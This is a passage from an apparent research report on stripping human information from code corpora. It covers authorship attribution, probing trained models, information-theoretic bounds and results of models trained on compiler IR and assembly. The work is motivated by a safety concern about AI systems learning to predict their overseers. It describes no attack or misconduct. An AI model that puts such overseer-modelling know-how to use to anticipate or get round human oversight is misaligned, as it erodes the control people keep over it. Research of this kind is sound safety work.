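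They also deleted keywords, operators and punctuation from Java, and words such as conjunctions and pronouns from English. This widened the gap between the two languages from 4.3 to 6.6 bits, so the names and values that programmers choose must be very repetitive. But Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, found that code without its syntax tokens was only slightly more predictable than English. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, attributed the disagreement to differences in how the two teams removed syntax.

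A narrow subject can also make writing repetitive. Rahman and colleagues found that technical discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, were about as repetitive as code. In the parse tree study, Casalnuovo and colleagues found that US laws and cooking recipes came within just over 1 bit of Java. Casalnuovo's team suggests that people use familiar phrases when a text is hard to write or when misreading it could have serious consequences. That may explain the laws, but recipes are probably repetitive mainly because they are all about cooking.

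### Experiments with programmers

If programmers choose familiar forms to help readers, they should prefer those forms when shown a familiar and an unfamiliar version of the same code. In the 2019 study, Casalnuovo and colleagues showed 60 people pairs of equivalent Java lines, such as one with `10 + length` and one with `length + 10`. Participants chose the line that a language model found more predictable 61.9% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The more predictable line was the majority choice in 80% of the pairs that reversed a comparison, but in only 50% of those that added optional parentheses. The researchers had picked pairs with unusually large differences in predictability, so the preference is probably weaker for ordinary code.

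Familiar code is also slightly quicker to understand. In *Does Surprisal Predict Code Comprehension Difficulty?*, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan asked people to work out the results of short expressions and analysed answers from 111 participants. Correct answers took an average of 21.8 seconds for the more predictable version of an expression and 23.3 seconds for the less predictable one. Changing `hours * 60 * 60` to `60 * hours * 60` added 22.5 seconds, the largest effect in the expected direction. But adding a pair of parentheses to one line shortened the time by 26.1 seconds, even though it made the line less predictable.

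Eye tracking has not confirmed the effect. Dodd, Reese and Morgan (2024), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Surprisal and Processing in Programming Languages*, analysed recordings of 147 people reading short Java programs. In ordinary prose, people look longer at surprising words, but surprisal had no significant effect on how long these readers looked at a piece of code. Each person read at most two programs, of 11 to 22 lines, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

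Brain imaging has produced conflicting results. Dodd and colleagues cite two studies in which reading code used many of the same brain areas as reading language, and a third in which it relied on a general-purpose system instead. Neither result shows how many things a programmer can keep in mind.

These experiments test small choices within a line, so they don't show that people write short functions or shallow nesting because of working memory. Developers have formulas for predicting how hard a program is to understand. *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (Peitek, Apel and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers dispute the validity of these formulas because they use simple properties of the code and rarely account for how people think.

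The results still matter for the safety argument because a language model trained on source code learns which forms are common, and common forms are somewhat easier for people to read. This gives the model a crude measure of what reviewers find difficult, even if its training data never mentioned a reviewer.

### What survives compilation

Compilation removes much of what these experiments measured, such as optional parentheses and the order of many comparisons, but the larger structure is harder to remove.

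Parnas observed in 1972 that the two indexing programs he compared could be identical once assembled, because the machine's version only has to run, and people use other versions to understand and change the program. Frequent calls between modules would slow the program, so he suggested a tool that would insert the called code directly. He noted that the boundaries between modules might then be unclear in the resulting code. Compilers now routinely insert called code this way, a technique known as inlining.

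Functions that the compiler doesn't inline remain separate, and a model can work out which ones call which. It can also infer some data structures. If a C programmer keeps a passenger's age and fare in one record, the compiled code reads both at fixed distances from the same address. Interfaces between shared libraries also persist, because each library has to work with programs that someone else compiled. If Conway is right, these interfaces often mark the boundaries between organizations, so compilation may preserve the social structure of programming better than it preserves a programmer's choice of small functions.

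The compiler also affects these measurements. A single function of 200 instructions may be five short ones that the compiler inlined. Compiling without inlining would preserve more evidence of the programmer's choices, while optimizing the whole program at once would remove more.

There is little evidence on how much of the regularity of human-written code remains in machine code. Sweet (1978), in *Empirical Estimates of Program Entropy*, set out to measure the entropy of compiled programs to store them compactly. A modern version of the study would need to distinguish the repetition programmers write from the repetition the compiler adds. Researchers could start by compiling the same source at several optimization levels and comparing how predictable the outputs are.

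### Programs made without a reader in mind

A superoptimizer searches for the shortest sequence of instructions that computes a given function, whether or not people can read it. Massalin described the first one in *Superoptimizer* (1987). As Cox explains in a 2008 post, also titled *Superoptimizer*, it tries every sequence up to a certain length and keeps those that pass a test. The sequences that pass are usually correct, but a person has to check them.

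One example finds the sign of a number, which is −1, 0 or 1. *Code Gems* (2009) gives a version in C much like this:

```c
int sign(int x) {
    if (x < 0) return -1;
    if (x == 0) return 0;
    return 1;
}
```

Massalin's superoptimizer found three instructions for an Intel processor:

```
cwd
neg ax
adc dx, dx
```

The number starts in the register `ax`, and the answer ends up in `dx`. The first instruction sets `dx` to −1 if the number is negative and to 0 otherwise. The second negates the number, which also sets a one-bit carry flag to 1 unless the number was zero. The third adds `dx` to itself and adds the carry.

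| Starting number | `dx` after `cwd` | Carry after `neg` | `dx` after `adc` |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −1 | 1 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

The C version handles the three cases separately, as a person might explain them. The machine's version handles them all without branches, using the carry flag in the kind of trick that Dijkstra wanted programmers to avoid. *Any further work on superoptimizer?* (Smotherman, 1992) reports that Massalin's program also found branch-free routines for absolute values and for the larger of two numbers. Such routines reflect the limits of the hardware rather than those of a reader, because branches can delay a processor.

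However, this contrast applies only to very short programs. A routine of three instructions has no room for modules, so it can't show whether a large program written without readers in mind would have them. AlphaDev, a more recent system discussed later, also worked on short routines.

### Is modularity specifically human?

Any designer with limited resources may need modules. A superoptimizer choosing from 50 instructions has about 312 million possible sequences of five instructions to search, but nearly 100 quadrillion sequences of ten. If the task splits into two independent halves of five instructions each, it has to search only 625 million sequences in total, a saving that does not depend on human memory.

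Most of Parnas's argument is equally general. If a change affects only one module, it is less likely to break the others, whoever or whatever makes the change. Living things also have fairly separate parts, such as cells and organs, although evolution has no working memory and no readers. Conway's law applies to any group of designers who can't all communicate freely. Eight people form 28 pairs, but splitting them into groups of five and three leaves only 13 pairs within the groups. A group of AI agents with limited communication might divide a program in much the same way.

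Dijkstra's lecture offers some support for both explanations. He presents layered designs as a way to live with human limits, but he also says that we understand walls in terms of bricks, and bricks in terms of crystals. The layers may be a feature of the world that any designer would find useful, or partly a feature of how people think about the world.

The general explanation is more convincing for why modules exist at all, but their typical size may depend on who designs them. A designer who can keep track of 500 things at once might write much longer functions than one who can manage five. Conway mentions a common management rule that nobody should have more than about seven subordinates, and other kinds of designers might settle on a different number. We are therefore more likely to learn about people in particular from quantities like these than from the fact that programs have parts.

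To test this, researchers would need programs by designers with different limits. They could use a system that learned to program by trial and error, without human examples, and whose memory they could adjust. Current AI models are unsuitable because they learned from human code. Researchers could give the system the same large tasks as human programmers, including later changes to the requirements, and compile all the programs in the same way. If function sizes and nesting depths stayed the same whatever the memory limit, and matched those in human programs, the structure would mostly reflect the tasks. If the sizes and depths grew with the memory limit, those in human code would contain information about human memory.

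A cheaper experiment would be to measure programmers' working memory and have each of them write the same large program alone. If the memory explanation is right, people with more working memory should write longer, more deeply nested functions. But finding no difference wouldn't rule out the explanation, because many programmers learn to keep functions short regardless of their own memory.

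## Measuring the human information that remains

A developer can test a treated corpus for remaining human information by trying to predict something about the programmers from their code. The result depends heavily on the setup, and a careless test can miss most of the information or find some where there is none.

### Setting up the test

The developer first chooses a human variable, meaning a fact about people that the code might reveal. Each variable has its own false clues, which let a classifier score well without using anyone's style.

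| Variable | Where the labels could come from | A possible false clue |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Contest entries, commit records | The subject of a project |
| Experience | Contest ratings, years of activity | Longer programs for harder tasks |
| Country | Public profiles | Libraries for local banks or maps |
| Team | Owner of the repository | Code copied within the team |
| Human or AI origin | Code older than AI assistants, code generated for the test | Newer versions of libraries |

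Giving everyone the same tasks removes many of these clues. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026) warns about a related problem in university courses, where students start from the same skeleton code and follow the same lecture examples. A model can seem to recognize the students when it has only learned the structure of the assignment. The developer should therefore also test the classifier on tasks that were not in its training data, as Horlboge and colleagues did.

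The split between training and test data depends on what the classifier predicts. A classifier that identifies authors needs training examples from every candidate, so the developer trains it on some of each person's projects and tests it on others. For a trait such as country, the developer should also test it on people whose code was not in the training data. Otherwise the classifier could get the country right just by recognizing the author.

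The developer has to train the classifier on treated code, because testing with one trained only on untreated code makes almost any treatment look good. The developer should also train a second classifier on the untreated versions of the same programs. The difference between the two scores shows how much the treatment helped against that kind of classifier.

When groups differ in size, a classifier can score higher than one divided by the number of possible answers by always giving the most common answer. If 80% of the programmers are beginners, a classifier that always answers "beginner" is right 80% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies within each group, would be 50%. Barkhordar and Thapa asked language models whether they had written a given program, when a third of the programs were the model's own. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 65.7% of the time on one benchmark,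 slightly below the 66.7% it would have scored by always answering "no".

Simple rules are another useful baseline. Barkhordar and Thapa asked GPT-5 to pick its own program from pairs in which Grok 4 Fast had written the other. GPT-5 was right 81.9% of the time, but always picking the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time.

If the score is still high, the developer should look at the features that have the most influence on the classifier. In the binaries that Ali and colleagues examined, many of these were misread data. Barkhordar and Thapa found a simpler artifact in programs by a model called Codestral, which had left a stray formatting marker in 79 of its 257 answers. GPT-5 recognized Codestral's programs slightly better than any of their rules did, but it was right on 72.2% of those with the marker and exactly half of the rest. An early version of one of their prompts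 listed the two authors' names in the same order as their programs, and most models scored between 86 and 99% from the order alone.

Pairs of programs that have become identical should stay in the test, with the classifier's answer counted as a guess that is right half the time. Barkhordar and Thapa left such pairs out, which made sense for their question about what models can recognize, but excluding them makes a treatment look less effective than it is. If 30% of pairs are identical and a classifier is right on 70% of the others, its accuracy over the whole set is 64%.

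Attribution accuracy also depends on the amount of code per person. In *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026), accuracy on contest code was only 11 to 28% with about ten solutions per author. A developer who tests a small sample may therefore underestimate what a model could learn from the full corpus.

In most of the studies that Horváth and colleagues reviewed, a classifier chooses a program's author from a fixed list. A training corpus usually comes without such a list. Judging whether two programs have the same author is closer to what a model might learn from the corpus, and the developer can run that test on people who were not in the training data.

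### Traits other than identity

Several studies have used ordinary source code to predict which groups programmers belong to. In *Classification of computer programming contest programs*, a thesis from the University of Lethbridge, classifiers predicted programmers' gender with 91.7% accuracy when everyone had solved the same problems and 86.4% when the problems differed. They predicted their region with 75.2% accuracy.

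These classifiers used only the number of lines, the number of independent paths through the program, and counts of operators and the values they act on. Standardizing names and layout would change the line count but leave much of the rest intact. The accuracies may be too high, though, because the classifiers could have recognized individuals if the same person's programs were in both the training and test data. Gender may also correlate with experience or region in a particular contest, so a classifier could predict it without any general difference between men's and women's code.

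*Investigating the Impact of Programming Styles to Improve Code Quality* (Abdullah, 2025) extended this work to more than 700,000 C++ programs from GitHub and the contest site Codeforces. Models given the code itself predicted gender, region and expertise better than models given only measurements of it. In *Programmed differently?* (2024), Brooke studied 1,728 open-source Python projects and could also predict gender from style. Women's and men's code differed in structure and file organization, but Brooke found no evidence of a difference in quality.

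Skill seems harder to predict. *Exploring the Impact of Code Style in Identifying Good Programmers* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.695 on C++ contest programs, where random guessing would score 0.5. The programs fell into four style clusters, none of which was specific to good programmers.

Some of the programmers' traits are in the records kept with the code. *Organizational Artifacts of Code Development* (2021) predicted a repository's country from development activity, such as its history of changes, without analysing the source code. An AI developer can remove that kind of evidence by leaving the history out of the training corpus.

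### The uncertainty score

Accuracy depends only on the classifier's first choice. Horlboge and colleagues' uncertainty score also uses the classifier's confidence in each author. It is 1 minus the range of the k confidence values closest to the true author's, including the true author's own. Suppose the confidences for four authors are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0, and k = 3. If the first author wrote the program, the three values are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the score is 0.3. If the second author wrote it, the values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0, so the score is 0.9. The higher score correctly indicates that the second author is well hidden, although the classifier would wrongly attribute the program to the first.

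The random forest that scored 0.84 on untreated code still identified the right author 69% of the time. With 30 authors and k = 5, a classifier can get that score by assigning the true author a confidence of 0.19 and each of the other 29 about 0.028. It then ranks the true author first, even though the gap is only 0.16.

Horlboge and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold of 1 − 1/n for n authors, or about 0.967 for 30. The random forest's score does not reach it. But this threshold can also fail when a classifier identifies the right author every time. If the classifier always assigns 0.06 to the true author and about 0.032 to each of the others, the score is 0.972, which is above the threshold.

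The uncertainty score can even fall when authors become harder to identify, although it should rise. After the 13 standardizing rules and retraining, the random forest's accuracy fell to 53%, but its uncertainty score also fell, from 0.84 to 0.81. The neural network's score averaged 0.49 in the same test, but some authors scored close to 1 and others close to 0. The score is therefore best used as a supplement to accuracy and reported separately for each author.

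### From accuracy to bits

Accuracies from tests with different numbers of candidate authors are hard to compare. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts each accuracy into a minimum amount of information that the code still reveals about its author.

With n equally likely authors, you need log₂ n bits to identify one, which is 4.32 bits for 20 authors. Now suppose a classifier gives an answer and is wrong with probability e. To find the true author, you would first need to know whether the answer is right. This takes h(e) bits on average, where

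h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If the answer is wrong, the author is one of the n − 1 others, which takes at most log₂(n − 1) more bits. The code must have supplied the rest, so the information I about the author in each program satisfies

I ≥ log₂ n − h(e) − e log₂(n − 1)

Ali and colleagues' classifier picked the right author out of 20 in 54% of cases, working from optimized code and a disassembler that read only the code. The error rate e is therefore 0.46, which makes h(e) 0.995 and e log₂ 19 1.954. Subtracting both from log₂ 20, which is 4.32, leaves about 1.4 bits, enough to narrow 20 equally likely candidates to between seven and eight.

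| Test | Candidates | Accuracy (%) | Bits needed to identify an author | Bits in each program, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binaries, O2, disassembler reads only code | 20 | 54 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Binaries, unoptimized | 20 | 82 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Binaries, unoptimized | 100 | 63 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| C source after the 13 rules, retrained | 30 | 53 | 4.9 | 1.6 |

The second and third rows come from the same replication. Accuracy was lower with 100 candidates because the larger test was harder, but the minimum information was slightly higher, so the programs revealed no less about who wrote them.

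These figures have a margin of error because they are calculated from measured accuracies. If a developer tested 100 programs and got 54%, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 44 to 64%, which would put the minimum between 1.0 and 1.8 bits. The figures also include information from any false clues the classifier used. The binaries in the first row still had their symbol tables, so some of those 1.4 bits may have come from names.

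### Why a failed classifier proves little

Fano's inequality gives only a minimum for the information about the author that remains in the code. If a classifier picks the right author out of 20 only 5% of the time, which is no better than chance, that minimum is zero. The code could still contain all 4.3 bits needed to identify the author, in a form that the classifier can't use.

Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, gave language models pairs of contest programs and asked whether the same person had written both. GPT-3.5 was right 54% of the time, because it almost always answered that the authors were different. GPT-4o, with no special training, was right about 88% of the time on the same 200 pairs. A developer who tested only GPT-3.5 might have concluded that the programs were nearly anonymous.

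Choi and colleagues also asked models to pick the author of a C++ file from 500 GitHub users, given one sample of each user's code. The samples didn't fit into one prompt, so the researchers ran a tournament. The model chose the most similar author from each group of up to 12, and the winners then competed, which reduced the field from 500 to 42, then 4, then 1. GPT-4o named the right author 66% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 65%. If a file and its author's sample came from the same repository, some of these matches may have come from recognizing the project. But both models are now old, and a current one would probably do better.

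Training a language model to identify authors also improves accuracy. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, collected 4,753 short solutions by 198 users of the practice site LeetCode. An older neural network that takes paths through the syntax tree identified the author correctly 32% of the time, compared with 74% for a fine-tuned language model, DeepSeek-Coder. DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy rose from 50% on snippets of up to 50 tokens to 82% on those of 501 to 1,000, so a test on short functions will underestimate how well authors can be identified from longer files.

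DeepSeek-Coder identified the author of 95% of the C# programs but only 72% of the C++ ones. Only 4 people in the data wrote C#, compared with 142 who wrote C++, so recognizing that a program was in C# was enough to rule out nearly everyone. Dipongkor and colleagues instead think accuracy was lower for C++ because the solutions were more alike.

A model can fail to identify who wrote treated code even when clues to authorship remain. After Barkhordar and Thapa normalized programs by GPT-5 and Grok, GPT-5 could no longer tell which program in a pair was its own, and its accuracy fell from 81.9% to 45.2%. A simple classifier trained on short runs of characters was still right on 93.9% of the normalized pairs. Normalization had removed the clues GPT-5 used when simply asked, such as documentation, but left plenty for a classifier trained on examples.

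Scores below chance are informative too. Barkhordar and Thapa asked GPT-5.3-Codex which of two programs Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and it was right only 7.8% of the time. It usually chose the program with a docstring, but Opus rarely wrote them. Reversing every answer would give 92.2% accuracy. With two candidates, Fano's inequality gives the same minimum for both accuracies, about 0.6 bits of information about authorship out of a possible 1.

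In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed that a trait can seem to disappear during training and then be detectable again afterward. They trained neural networks to predict simple properties of tweets, such as whether an emoji was positive or negative. At the same time, they trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the first network's internal representation. The first network learned to make the adversary fail.

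Elazar and Goldberg found that some information about the trait remained even though the adversary's accuracy stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. They froze the first network and trained a new classifier on its representations. In one case, the new classifier reached 56.0%, compared with 49.0% for the adversary, although the two had the same design and used the same data. Across four combinations of task and trait, the new classifiers scored between 56 and 63%. The first network had learned to prevent one particular adversary from predicting the trait while that adversary was still changing.

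An accuracy of 56% corresponds to only about 0.01 bits per tweet, but the information adds up when one person has written many tweets. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 100 tweets by the same person would be right nearly nine times in ten. Errors in real data would be correlated, so the gain would be smaller. The same applies to a programmer with hundreds of files in a corpus.

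### Usable information

Since different classifiers find different amounts of information, it makes sense to define information relative to the observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call this V-information, where V is the set of prediction methods that the observer can use. Let X be the code and Y the fact about its author. The definition compares how well the best method in V can predict Y with and without the code:

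I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprisal that any method in V can reach without the code, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with it. If V contains every possible method, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose there are 20 equally likely authors, so the average surprisal without the code is 4.32 bits. On four test programs, the best classifier in V assigns the true author probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/32. The surprisals are 1, 1, 2 and 5 bits, which average 2.25. The code therefore provides about 2.1 usable bits per program. Unlike Fano's inequality, this calculation uses the classifier's probabilities, so a correct second choice can still raise the estimate.

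*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of this measure for single examples, which can be negative. In the example above, the fourth program's value is 4.32 − 5, or about −0.7 bits, because the classifier did worse with the code than it would have without it. A developer could rank a corpus by this value, then treat the most revealing programs again or drop them.

Xu and colleagues illustrate V-information with encryption. An observer with unlimited computing power can learn as much about the sender's plans from an encrypted message as from the plain text. Anyone else can learn about them only from the plain text. Decrypting the message therefore increases the usable information, which V-information measures, even though processing can never increase mutual information.

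Removing information from code can also make its author easier to identify. Caliskan and colleagues' classifier for compiled programs became far more accurate after they discarded most of its features. This made the information about the author easier to use, though it can't have added any. A treatment meant to remove style could accidentally do the same by removing irrelevant variation and leaving a personal habit easier to find.

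The developer therefore must choose an observer at least as capable as the model that will train on the corpus. If the candidate authors are equally likely, enlarging the set of methods V cannot lower the usable information, so a strong observer gives the safer estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that V-information can be estimated reliably from samples if V is not too complex. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many programs.

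Training may not find the best method in V, in which case the estimate will tend to be too low. Fine-tuning models of several sizes on the treated code provides a partial check. If the usable information is still rising at the largest size, a bigger model would probably find more.

### What every programmer has in common

The formula for V-information also shows why attribution tests miss traits that every programmer shares. If Y is "gets tired", the answer is "yes" for everyone in the corpus, so an observer can predict it perfectly without seeing the code. H_V(Y) is already zero, and the code can't lower it. A corpus could score zero on every variable in the table at the start of this section and still teach a model when people retire and how high a pitch they can hear.

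To measure the human information that remains, the developer needs to test what a model has learned from the corpus. Comparing human code with AI-generated code doesn't measure it, because AI models learned most of their habits from people.

### Tests on the trained model

The most direct test is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to real programs and to altered copies. Researchers can choose programs that were not in its training data and that contain a fact about people, such as the bus fare function with its threshold of 65. They then change the number in a copy, for example to 47, and compile both versions. If the model consistently assigns higher probability to the real versions, it may have learned something about people.

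The model may also have learned only that 65 is a common number, partly because it is the standard code for the letter A. The developer can control for this by making the same swap in programs where the number has nothing to do with age. If the model has linked 65 to the fare setting, its preference for 65 should be stronger in the fare program than in the others. Marosi and Antal's paired chess positions worked in a similar way.

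To probe a trained model, the developer runs it on programs by people whose traits are known, records its internal activations and trains a small classifier to predict the traits from those activations. Elazar and Goldberg probed DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which emoji fits a sentence. The classifiers predicted race with 84.7% accuracy, and gender and age with about 67%, although nobody had trained DeepMoji to predict any of these traits. The race labels came partly from dialect, so they were unusually easy to recover from text.

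Probes need controls, because a probe may find a trait that was already plain in the input without any work by the model. The developer should train the same probe on the activations of an untrained copy of the model. If that probe works equally well, training on the corpus has added little to what a probe can detect. A failed probe, like any failed classifier, does not prove that the trait is absent.

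The third test measures how much human data the model needs to learn to predict people. The developer picks a task, such as predicting which of two patches a reviewer approved, and fine-tunes the model on more and more examples until it reaches a set accuracy. Suppose an untrained model of the same size needs 100,000 examples, a model trained on ordinary source code needs 5,000, and one trained on the treated corpus needs 60,000. The treatment would then have removed most, but not all, of the advantage gained from training on ordinary source code.

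Some of the remaining head start would not come from knowledge of people, because a model that has learned to follow long programs is better at learning almost anything about patches. A fourth model, trained on randomly generated programs, would help separate this general skill from knowledge of people. The task also has to suit a model that has never trained on English, so it could use reviewers' yes-or-no decisions or the timing of key presses, but not reviewers' comments.

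This test is closest to Kumar and Garrabrant's concern, since it measures how far a system is from predicting its overseers. Marosi and Antal ran tests of this kind on chess models and on a language model trained on very little Rust, and Elazar and Goldberg ran their probes on models trained on tweets. Neither team studied a model trained on standardized or compiled code.

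## Checking what a model trained on the result can do

Hiding authors and human traits is worthwhile only if a model trained on the treated code can still do technical work. Several teams have built language models for IR or assembly, and some work well. But most of these models started as ordinary models already trained on books, web pages and source code, none of which a treated corpus contains. The first thing to check about any such result is therefore whether the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were initially set at random or copied from an earlier model.

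### A compiler model that started from random weights

Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization*, ran close to the right experiment. They used the architecture of Meta's smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and started with random weights. But they kept Llama 2's tokenizer, whose list of common text fragments reflects ordinary writing.

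The model trained on a million functions in LLVM IR, about 373 million tokens. About 61% of the functions came from public C and C++ code, and the rest from tools that generate random programs to test compilers. The team removed comments, debug data and irregular spacing but kept the strings. In one later error, the model dropped a character while copying a 493-character string.

For each unoptimized function, the model had to list the optimization passes that would leave the fewest instructions. The correct answers came from an automatic search that compiled each training function about 37,000 times with different passes, so no human judgement went into them. During training, the model also had to write out the optimized function. Without that part of the training, it saved 16% fewer instructions on a small test set, and when the researchers halved the training data, it saved 21% fewer.

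On 100,000 functions that were not in the training data, the model's choices produced 3.0% fewer instructions than Oz, the compiler's setting for small code. The search saved 5.0% but needed 2.5 billion extra compilations. Plain Oz was already the best choice for 93% of these functions, so the code the model wrote is a better test of what it learned. That code compiled 90% of the time and matched the compiler's output character for character 68% of the time.

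The model's errors were the kind a compiler has to avoid. In one case, it was right to replace a calculation with a single number, but it gave the wrong number. In another, it left out a loop that never ends for some inputs, which changes what the function does.

A model can therefore learn a good deal about what IR means without training on books or source code. But the functions were no longer than about two kilobytes, and the model only rewrote programs it was given, so the experiment didn't test whether it could write a new one.

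### What Code Llama added

A year later, Cummins and colleagues built LLM Compiler from Code Llama, Meta's model for source code. They trained it on another 546 billion tokens, mostly IR, assembly and examples of the compiler at work. In the first stage, they used 15% natural language data, nearly all of it about code, to preserve Code Llama's existing skills.

LLM Compiler was then fine-tuned on two tasks, one after the other. When choosing optimization passes, it achieved 77% of the gain from an automatic search. It also learned to turn assembly back into IR. Compiling that IR reproduced the original assembly exactly in 14% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

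The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter version without some of the stages. The table shows the results on 500 programs for each task.

| Training besides the task itself | Choosing passes: share of the search's gain (%) | Disassembly: output that compiles back to assembly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 72 | 9 |
| Code Llama | 75 | 39 |
| Code Llama, then IR and assembly | 76 | 44 |
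| All stages | 77 | 49 |

Starting from Code Llama added only 3 points when the model had to choose passes, but 30 points when it had to produce IR from assembly. A list of passes is short and drawn from a fixed set, but disassembly requires a long, grammatically correct answer, so a model already trained to write code has a large advantage there.

A developer with a treated corpus would train a model from random weights on the hundreds of billions of tokens of IR and assembly, but the table has no row for such a model. The 9% in the first row is probably too low an estimate for it, because the model in that row had trained only on examples of the disassembly task.

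LLM Compiler's scores probably overestimate what a model could learn from code without human style alone. After its compiler training, the 13-billion-parameter version solved 26% of HumanEval's Python problems on the first try, compared with 36% for Code Llama. These problems are written in English, so the model had kept much of what it learned from human text. A model that has already trained on explanations of sorting, and on thousands of sorting functions with helpful names, needs to learn less from a sorting routine in assembly.

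### Later models, all with a human start

The remaining results on IR and assembly in this section all come from models that first trained on ordinary text and code. These results can't establish what a model trained only on a treated corpus could do, but they show which parts of low-level code are hard even after that earlier training.

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on control flow in *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?* by asking them to list the basic blocks in a program's IR and the jumps between them. GPT-4 got everything right for 39 of 164 programs, and loops caused particular trouble. Code Llama got no program entirely right, although it specialized in code.

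Models were also unreliable at writing assembly. In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had models translate 20 short C routines, such as matrix multiplication and image rotation. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced working assembly 28% of the time for Intel and AMD chips, 35% for ARM and 32% for RISC-V, a newer open design. Invalid instructions were the most common error. Zhang and colleagues think ARM and RISC-V were easier because their instructions are simpler, although programs for them are longer and sometimes exceeded the model's output limit.

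These models are now old, and training models to reason step by step helped a great deal. In *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 3 of 151 loop-heavy programs from IR to assembly, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 translated 69. The researchers then had DeepSeek-R1 write rules for future translations based on its own failed and repaired attempts. On 25 test programs, the rules raised correct translations from 11 to 16. After further rounds of optimization, 14 of the 16 ran faster than Clang's O3 output. In one program, Clang's code searched for a match by checking one number at a time, while DeepSeek-R1's version compared four at once.

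The gain came entirely from the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The rules are English sentences, such as an instruction to clear the return register in functions that return nothing. A model that had never trained on English couldn't use them, so its developer would have to get the same improvement from more training.

Specialized training can greatly improve a model that is poor at translating IR. Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1.4 billion tokens of paired IR to translate GCC's GIMPLE into LLVM IR. Before this training, almost none of the model's translations of contest programs passed their tests. Afterwards, 63% did, as did 79% of its translations of functions from real projects. The fine-tuned model, IRIS-14B, beat general models with up to a trillion parameters.

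On the same contest programs, LLM Compiler's translations compiled 81% of the time, more often than IRIS-14B's, but fewer than 1 in 200 passed the tests. A developer who measured only whether the output compiles would have wrongly picked LLM Compiler.

Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues also compared two training sets of 82,000 examples each. The model trained on varied public code passed 76% of the tests, while the one trained on contest programs passed 60%. The test functions came from public projects, which favoured the first model. Still, a developer who drops whole categories of software from a corpus should expect some loss of skill, even if the corpus stays the same size.

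The most recent tests use instruction sets that are rare in training data. In *ISA-Bench*, Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian (2026) gave 14 open models five puzzle games, each with its own small programming language. One game has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result isn't positive. To add a to b, a program must subtract a from zero and then subtract the result from b. Nearly 89% of first attempts at this game were not valid programs. The best model, Gemma-4 31B, solved 56 of the 92 puzzles across all five games. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

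*CodegenBench* (2026) tested nine leading models on three kinds of processor. The models did worst on Sunway, a Chinese supercomputer processor, which had the least public documentation and example code. A model trained on a compiled corpus would instead have seen a vast number of examples for its processor, but no documentation.

### Source code without names or layout

Researchers have tested models on standardized source code, which is a milder treatment. They found that names matter most when a model has to identify a program's purpose.

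In *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o recognized a Python program as a game of Minesweeper. After the researchers replaced the names in the code, GPT-4o described it line by line and didn't mention the game. Across a set of similar programs, the score for its summaries of whole classes fell from 87 to 59 out of 100. For contest solutions, the score fell only from 73 to 70. Contest programmers mostly use names like `a` and `n` anyway, and the algorithm itself shows what the program is for.

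Renaming also made models worse at predicting a program's output, even though names don't affect the output. First-try accuracy fell from 86% to 76% on the first kind of program and from 85% to 71% on contest solutions. Le and colleagues suggest that familiar names help a model recall code it has memorized.

Stronger models may rely less on names. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, had seven models translate short functions into Python and tested the results. They disguised the functions in five ways, including numbering the names, stripping comments and spacing, and adding code that never runs. The table shows the average share of translations that passed.

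| Model | Original code (%) | Disguised code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8 | 59.6 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1 | 48.9 |

These numbers are encouraging, but the task was easy in two ways. The functions came from HumanEval, which has been public since 2021, so the models may have recognized some of them. The model could also receive any problem description that came with a function, and a treatment that only changes names would have left that description readable.

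All the models in both studies had trained on ordinary code, so part of any drop in performance comes from the unfamiliar input, as in the static tests of authorship. But these models could also fill in missing information using what they had learned from ordinary code. A model trained only on treated code would have less to draw on.

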